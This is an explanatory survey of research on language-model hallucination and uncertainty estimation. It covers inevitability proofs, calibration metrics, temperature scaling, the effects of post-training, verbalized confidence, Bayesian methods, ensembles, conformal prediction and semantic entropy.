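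Hallucination rates still vary widely between models. For the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. All three models date from earlier in 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The rates appear to show how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give the right one. They can't be shares of all questions, since the site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%. The site is a secondary source, so its figures are best treated as rough. But the three models were within three points of each other on a general index of ability, so a gap this large would suggest that developers' choices strongly affect how often a model guesses.

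### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) think it is inevitable, and offer several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. One numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the right answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often.

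These proofs don't show how often such errors would come up in practice. They also leave no room for abstention, since the halting proof allows only yes or no as outputs. Kalai and colleagues counter claims of inevitability by describing a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated in their sense. On their account, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can abstain when uncertain.

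Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the computability proofs for similar reasons but still reaches their conclusion. Xu distinguishes a closed world, in which the training data represent the cases a system will meet later, from an open one, in which they may not. A model can correct false memories of its training data, because there are only finitely many facts to get right. But nothing guarantees that a pattern in past data will continue to hold. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to continue, until someone slaughters it.

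Xu also argues that abstention does not solve the problem. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. If it answered "I don't know" to everything outside its records, it would be no better than a database. Training a second model to catch errors doesn't help either, because that model would also have to judge unfamiliar cases.

This objection does not refute the singleton bound. The bound is a minimum for a closed world, and Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a further source of errors. Xu's argument does weaken the claim that models can simply abstain. The database with a calculator avoids hallucination by giving up most of what makes a language model useful. A more useful system has to decide when to abstain, and under distribution shift that decision can be wrong too. The dispute is therefore partly about words. A system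 that never hallucinates is possible, but nobody has shown how to build one that also answers freely about an unpredictable world.

### Can a model say anything new without hallucinating?

Even if calibration forces base models to hallucinate, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that do not appear in its training data. If the training data are all true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99% of the model's innovation is false. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model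 keeps innovating.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce new sums that are nearly all correct. Das and Srivastava tested a looser setting by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether each text could pass as a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors in modern language models.

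*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption of equal likelihood and adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If half of the frontier statements a model generates are true, it makes one discovery for each hallucination there. If a tenth are true, it makes one for every nine. Discovery would be practically impossible under the original assumption, yet language models have helped to make real discoveries, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention.

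They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and scored the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge ended. Models whose training data contained more once-seen facts made more discoveries. So the statistic that predicts hallucination can also predict discoveries, and removing every output that goes beyond the training data would remove those discoveries. A better approach is to check the outputs. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate. This should be easiest where checking takes little effort, as with a computer-checked proof.

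### Errors of reasoning

The singleton rate concerns missing knowledge, but many false statements have other causes. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. They counted an output as a hallucination if it was factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could affect a medical decision. Physicians audited the remaining hallucinations and traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge.

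Other results from the study fit this finding. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine through extra training. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. If missing facts had been the main problem, extra medical text should have helped more and extra reasoning less. But the physicians' figure is a share of the errors that remained, so it doesn't show how common reasoning failures were to begin with. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, also advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one evaluation dataset.

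Kalai and colleagues could reply that their theory includes poor models as a separate statistical cause of error. A model is poor in this sense if it can't represent the right pattern or hasn't learned it well. They illustrate this with a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". In both cases the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much text it was trained on.

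Counting letters is a modern example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and reliably found the one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the error was due to the first model, not a lack of data. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduces medical errors.

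This reply defends the inequality, which holds regardless of why valid statements are hard to tell from errors. But the reply explains less than the singleton rate does. The singleton rate is a property of the training data, so in principle a developer can measure it and predict a minimum error rate before testing the model. For poor models, the corresponding number is the lowest classification error that any model of that type could achieve. This is easy to work out for a trigram model and two sentences, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a large network answering medical questions, so we still have to test such a network to find out how often it reasons badly.

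## Does a network's stated confidence match how often it is right?

An error rate describes a whole set of answers, but someone deciding whether to act on a single answer wants to know how likely that one is to be right. An image classifier's softmax output is a probability, and a chatbot will give a percentage if asked. Researchers can test whether these probabilities are usable by comparing them with how often the answers are right.

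### Scoring confidence

The usual test sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in the first group and by zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.10. Suppose a second system gives the same answers but always states 65% confidence. Its ECE is zero because 130 of the 200 answers are right, although its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

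The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a system that always states 50% scores 0.25. The first system scores 0.245, which is worse than the second system's 0.2275. Relabeling the first system's 90% answers as 70% improves its score to 0.225, slightly better than the second system's. The advantage is small because the first system's two groups of answers differ little in accuracy.

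The AUROC, which measures only discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the system that always states 65% and about 0.55 for the other one, with or without the relabelling.

### Overconfident image classifiers

In 2005, researchers found that the neural networks of the time usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of larger networks. On the CIFAR-100 images, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen by more than its accuracy.

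This is consistent with Richard and Lippmann's proof that the training loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. The proof concerns the average loss over the whole training distribution, while training lowers the loss on a limited set of examples. Once a network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further just by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues saw the effect on test images late in one training run, when the cross-entropy loss got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They found that larger networks and weaker regularisation went with worse calibration, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

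Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, a T of 2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the other two. The classes stay in the same order, so the network's answers do not change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held out of training. For the 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

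Developers still use the method. *Intern-Decision* (2026) reports that a T of about 2 reduced a model's ECE by 0.124 on 96 test cases with known probabilities, but did not improve every case. The method also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

### Why base models are often well calibrated

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion weights, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, so that each answer was a single token, the larger models' probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration depended heavily on the format. Without lettered options, a model has to divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other wording of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above"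 also made calibration much worse.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for this calibration and extend it to free-text answers. They sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when this confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most common answer in those cases. That correction is easy to learn, so training on next-word prediction should already have made it.

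The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it is likely to give. It often can't when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but that calibration could fail after step-by-step reasoning or post-training. In their tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, only base models giving short answers were reliably well calibrated, as predicted. The explanation as a whole is still a conjecture, since they fully proved one of its three steps and weaker versions of the other two.

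If neural networks are built as statistical models, that lends some support to the claim that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, because fitting a model to text by maximum likelihood tends to calibrate it to that text. But *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match the frequencies of words perfectly and still give a false statement a high probability, because the statement is a plausible continuation. A popular misconception is one example.

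### What post-training changes

The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Calibration Ledger's summary of that result, *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made it less so. Calibration can differ even more between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), medical exam answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

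Reinforcement learning has this effect because it rewards a model for concentrating its probability on the preferred answer, as in the earlier example where a reward raised one answer from 70% to 95%. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked very badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The factor exp(reward/β) in the optimal solution suggests why this can work. If rewards rise in proportion to the logarithm of the original probability, training has the same effect as a temperature below 1, which a single temperature above 1 can undo. Rewards don't have to follow this pattern, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways no temperature could correct.

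In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) attribute the loss of calibration to the training objective. They argue that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning promote calibration because both use maximum likelihood estimation, while reinforcement learning degrades it. Direct preference optimisation also degrades it because it fits people's preferences rather than how often an answer is right. They restored a small model's calibration on seven tasks by fine-tuning it again after reinforcement learning.

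Developers can also include confidence in reinforcement learning. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes one such method, RLCR. Isha Puri, one of its lead authors, says that under ordinary reinforcement learning models become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". So post-training will usually harm calibration unless developers also train for it.

### Confidence stated in words

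Many companies do not give users access to their models' token probabilities, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two kinds of confidence in five chatbots, estimating each model's probabilities from ten sampled answers. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.140 for the model's probabilities and 0.068 for the percentages it stated. On science questions, the stated percentages were only slightly better, at 0.234 against 0.256, until the researchers asked for four possible answers with a probability for each, which cut the error to 0.065. (Their version of the ECE uses squared errors, so these figures are not comparable with those for image classifiers.)

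The improvement was mainly in calibration. On the trivia and science questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even the four-answer method left an error of 0.203. The advantage of stated confidence was much less consistent for Llama 2, an open model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, and that models asked to state their confidence are mostly overconfident. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) traces part of this overconfidence to suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a claim tends to agree with whatever it is shown. The paper's method asks the model about several incompatible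 answers separately, then divides each confidence by the total. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of three different birthdays for the same person, the method reduces each 90% to 33%.

### Calibration in newer models

The overconfidence has continued in more recent models, but it depends on how hard the questions are. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because one that lowers confidence enough for the hard questions will worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

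Correcting a network's confidence scores works well when developers have labelled examples of the same kind of question. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on any benchmark tested. However, a correction that uses only the confidence score treats all answers at 1.0 alike, so it can't show which of them are wrong.

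Noisy human behaviour is harder to predict than exam answers. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models predicted whether social media users would like a post. A model with 8 billion weights was right 53.6% of the time, but its average confidence was about 75% when it was right and nearly as high when it was wrong. Its Brier score of 0.294 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The model's probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty in the task, much of which is probably aleatoric because people are inconsistent about which posts they like.

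A larger model isn't necessarily better at judging its own answers. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compares four open models and one frontier model on three sets of questions and finds no systematic link between a model's size and the quality of its confidence estimates.

### Predicting success before trying

Knowing in advance whether a model can do a task is often more useful than judging its finished answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained a 52-billion-weight model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.15. On a story-completion task, the AUROC fell to 0.61 and the Brier score rose to 0.43, far worse than always stating 50%, because the model predicted failure almost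 everywhere. After the researchers added that task and others to the training, the scores improved to 0.85 and 0.11.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked commercial and open models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later versions have replaced.

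A second experiment showed that overconfidence can reduce a model's earnings. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. Half of the contracts were within the model's ability, so on average a model would earn nothing by accepting them all and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and earned more, even though it got no better at telling which ones it could complete.

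Barkan and colleagues found that the models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. A model that puts its chance of success above 50% on every contract will accept them all, however well it ranks them. Similarly, under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model whose confidence is always above the threshold for answering will never abstain.

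In these two experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before predicting the result. They allowed reasoning on longer tasks, but it did not make the predictions more accurate.

### What models learn from training on their own accuracy

Training clearly improves these predictions, but a good score does not reveal what a model has learned to predict. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this in ten fairly small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. This allowed the researchers to calculate two quantities exactly for each question. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly the model concentrated on any one option, right or wrong:

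consistency = 1 − H / ln M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, the sum of −p ln p over the options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 otherwise. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

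Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The researchers then trained each model, along with a small added output, to predict its accuracy from the question. They tested each model on topics left out of its training, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology. The average correlation on the new topics rose to 0.73. Part of that gain may come from replacing a stated percentage with a trained output.

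On medical questions, however, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When this model reliably chose the wrong option, its confidence was often high. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four options, though it scored far below that on many questions.

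Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's confidence having a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This seems to be because the arithmetic topics were much more alike. The test was multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training included addition and subtraction of such numbers and harder multiplications. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

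Yax and colleagues then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. Confidence also followed consistency early in training, on all questions. Later it came to follow accuracy, but in science and medicine it did so only on the training questions.

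The explanation can't be that the added output, which sat at the end of the network, simply copied the answer probabilities computed there. The researchers tested this by moving the output to the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but its overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and its close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues interpret the results as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can use the consistency of its own answers on any question, but it can learn its record of right and wrong answers only for questions like those it trained on. A model trained on inaccurate text may give a false answer as consistently as a true one, and it may have no internal signal that distinguishes them. Because consistency carries over to new topics, they see it as a useful but limited signal rather than a shortcut that fails under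 distribution shift. They did not test large models, free-text answers or questions that need reasoning, where the balance between the two kinds of self-knowledge could be different.

### When confidence is usable

These results support the view that a network's probabilities can be good estimates if developers have checked them against correct answers to the same kind of question and corrected them where necessary. The corrected probability is in effect the share of answers with similar scores that were right, and it remains valid as long as later questions resemble those used to measure it.

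Calibration training also leaves a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that cut the ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question, when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers. On unfamiliar ones, it cut the ECE from 30.5% to 18.2%, still slightly above the figure for familiar questions before training.

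Confident errors are a problem even without a shift in the data. Suppose a hospital's model answers 600 questions with near certainty and gets 540 right. Recalibration will correctly lower the stated confidence for those answers to 90%, but the 60 wrong answers will have the same 90% label as the right ones. If the hospital then uses the model in a new specialty, where it is just as consistent but gets only 400 of 600 right, the label will stay at 90% until someone checks a sample of answers from that specialty.

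## What can added methods of estimating uncertainty guarantee?

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence score that a network already gives. Other methods first collect more evidence, by varying the weights, training further networks, comparing scores with labelled cases, or asking the same question several times. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, shows that they differ widely in the resources they need. Bayesian methods and ensembles need access to a model's weights and often extra training. Comparing repeated answers takes only a few more calls to the model. Conformal prediction needs a labelled sample of cases and then little more than arithmetic.

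### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training picks one setting of the weights, even though many others may fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network gives every setting a probability. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights that doesn't depend on the data, and updates it:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The updated distribution is the posterior. To make a prediction, the method averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Unlike the single estimate of 3/4 in the earlier coin example, the posterior reflects whether there were four tosses or four million.

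Averaging predictions over the posterior would guarantee calibrated probabilities if the true weights were a random draw from the prior. But nobody knows how to choose a realistic prior for weights that have no physical meaning, and nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior. Variational methods fit a simple distribution, usually bell-shaped, as closely to it as possible. The Laplace approximation centres a bell curve on the weights of a trained network. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and wide where the loss is flat. In directions that leave every prediction unchanged, the curve is as wide as the prior.

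Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, an October preprint, make the Laplace approximation cheaper by varying the weights only in the few directions where the loss curves most. In each direction:

variance = 1 / (β × curvature of the average loss + 1 / prior variance)

β sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney leave the number of examples out of β. They then add directions until the network's 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of held-out measurements.

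On a simple curve with 50 training points, their version needed two directions and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 points, theirs still needed two, while the standard version needed 43 and its predictions became clearly worse. On a network with about a million weights that predicted the strength of concrete, their version reached the target with three directions, while the standard version covered only about 60% of the measurements with 50 directions.

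These intervals do not come with a Bayesian guarantee. Edeling and Coveney chose the number of directions so that the intervals would cover 90% of the held-out cases, and they report coverage for those same cases. The intervals also appear to come from varying the weights alone, although the measurements they have to cover contain noise. Because β does not depend on the amount of data, the intervals need not narrow as data accumulate. For the coin, this approach would give equally wide intervals after four tosses and after four million. Edeling and Coveney accept that the standard version is not defective and that the two versions define different posteriors.

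There is less evidence for networks that produce text. Edeling and Coveney also tested a generator with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. Unaltered, it wrote 8,692 valid strings out of 10,000. Varying its weights in three directions cut this to 4,435. They present this as a test of sensitivity, not an attempt to improve the generator. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, adds that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations. (Highfield has co-written work with Coveney.)

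According to McGill University, Mame Diarra Touré and David Stephens built a Bayesian network that in one experiment used about 33 times fewer parameters than a common method of estimating uncertainty. But the weights are only one source of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning*, van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang also count errors in the input and in the training and test data, as well as faults in the model, and find that existing methods usually cover only some of these.

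### Ensembles

An ensemble is a simpler substitute for a posterior. Developers train, say, ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then average their probabilities. Suppose the average for a photograph is 50% cat and 50% dog. All ten networks may have given 50%, in which case they agree that the photograph is ambiguous. Or five may be 99% sure of a cat and five 99% sure of a dog. The usual measure of disagreement separates these cases:

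disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. When all ten networks give 50%, each network's entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. When they are split, each network's entropy is 0.06, so the disagreement is about 0.64.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that this has led researchers largely to abandon ensembles for large language models. Agreement among the networks also doesn't guarantee that they are right, because networks that learn from the same mislabelled photographs can all make the same mistake.

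### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Researchers often report the disagreement among an ensemble's members as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of their predictions as aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account of the distinction, in which more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

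*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the usual measure. The counterexample is like a machine with two buttons. Button A lights a red or green lamp at random. Button B always lights the same colour, but the factory chose that colour by tossing a coin. If all the training data come from button A, the probability that B lights red is 50%, and a million more presses of A will not change it, although one press of B would reveal its colour.

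The usual measure counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, since someone who knew the factory's choice would have none. Under the definition it can't be epistemic, because no amount of further training data would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. A hospital whose training scans all come from one make of scanner may have the second kind of uncertainty about scans from every other make.

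Aleatoric uncertainty is not fixed either. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but points out that measuring more features can reduce the aleatoric part. For example, knowing a writer's country might settle whether an ambiguous pen stroke is a 1 or a 7.

The measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to defend than the concepts. Young shows that if training leads every network to the correct 50% for button B, the ensemble's disagreement is zero, even though the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. If each network instead fits a fixed data set exactly, the disagreement can depend on how large the random starting weights were. *Position* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as Chen and colleagues', describes experiments in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic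 measures predicted noise in human labels about as well as aleatoric ones.

Some researchers still expect to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A talk abstract on iMechanica (2026) describes a Bayesian method that trains one network to predict the average outcome and another to estimate noise from the remaining errors. But the same abstract reports that no existing method separated them reliably in recent benchmarks. The distinction is still useful for deciding what data to collect, although a reported split depends heavily on how someone calculated it.

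### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without a prior. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and some labelled calibration cases not used in training.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases. For each one, we calculate a score that is high when the network did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. We sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. With the earlier probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the set contains cat and dog.

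This works because, if the new photograph is exchangeable with the 999 calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. The set includes the true label if that score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which means that at most 899 calibration scores are below it and its rank is 900 or less. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

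The proof assumes only one thing about the network, that it did not train on the calibration cases. A poor network therefore has the same guarantee as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger. The proof fails if exchangeability does not hold, which usually happens because of distribution shift.

Even without a shift, the 90% is only an average over possible calibration samples and over cases. Averaging over samples matters little here, because the long-run coverage for one sample of 999 will usually be between 88% and 92%. But averaging over cases can hide a serious failure. If the sets contain the right label 95% of the time for nine tenths of patients and 45% of the time for the rest, overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Calibrating separately for each group would give each one average coverage of 90%, but only if someone can identify the groups and label enough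 cases in each.

### Semantic entropy

A chatbot's answers do not come from a fixed list of labels, so many methods sample several answers and check whether they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that another language model judges to imply each other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, the sum of −p ln p, where p in the simplest version is each group's share of the answers.

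In one of their examples, the question is what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The semantic entropy is 0.67 if six of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, and zero if all ten agree.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. A detector trained on answers labelled right or wrong also scored 0.69, and did worse on kinds of questions that were not in its training data.

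The results depend on the task. For two small Qwen3 models, Ou and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.75 on trivia but only 0.46 to 0.53, about chance, on mathematics and programming. The mathematics result is weak evidence, because the models had to answer without reasoning and got nearly everything wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

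### Are sampling methods only clustering?

Chen and colleagues see that exclusion as the central problem. They argue that the main methods of estimating uncertainty in language models are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms", which sort items by similarity without any labels of which are correct. Such a method can measure how closely a model's answers agree, but not whether they are true. If a model gives the same false birthday ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true, though here the "clusters" are only regions of the network's internal activity.

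They also found that the methods pick out largely different questions as uncertain. On one set of science questions, they compared the 10% ranked most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% ranked most uncertain by a model's judgement of its own answers. Only about 15% of the questions in one group were also in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Other studies confirm that consistent falsehoods are common and hard to detect this way. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, depending on the dataset, all sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers that a model gave an average probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another, and over 68% of the confident errors persisted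 through all the resampling. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9–43% of one class of hallucinations, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

Defenders can reply that consistency is still evidence of truth, since an average AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance. The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models supports this. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning largely preserved that calibration, while direct preference optimisation damaged it. Consistency can also understate how likely an answer is to be right. When base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right, even though many samples disagreed with it.

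Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases raise the average, while the most dangerous errors go undetected. The evidence supports them on consistent falsehoods, but saying that these methods cannot distinguish true answers from false ones goes too far. Among the same highly confident answers, *The Alignment Paradox* found that the spread of token probabilities in the network's final layer, which also requires no labels, had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. But this measure is far from sufficient. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, 21–56% of the hallucinations with only one meaning also had token uncertainty below the typical level for correct answers.

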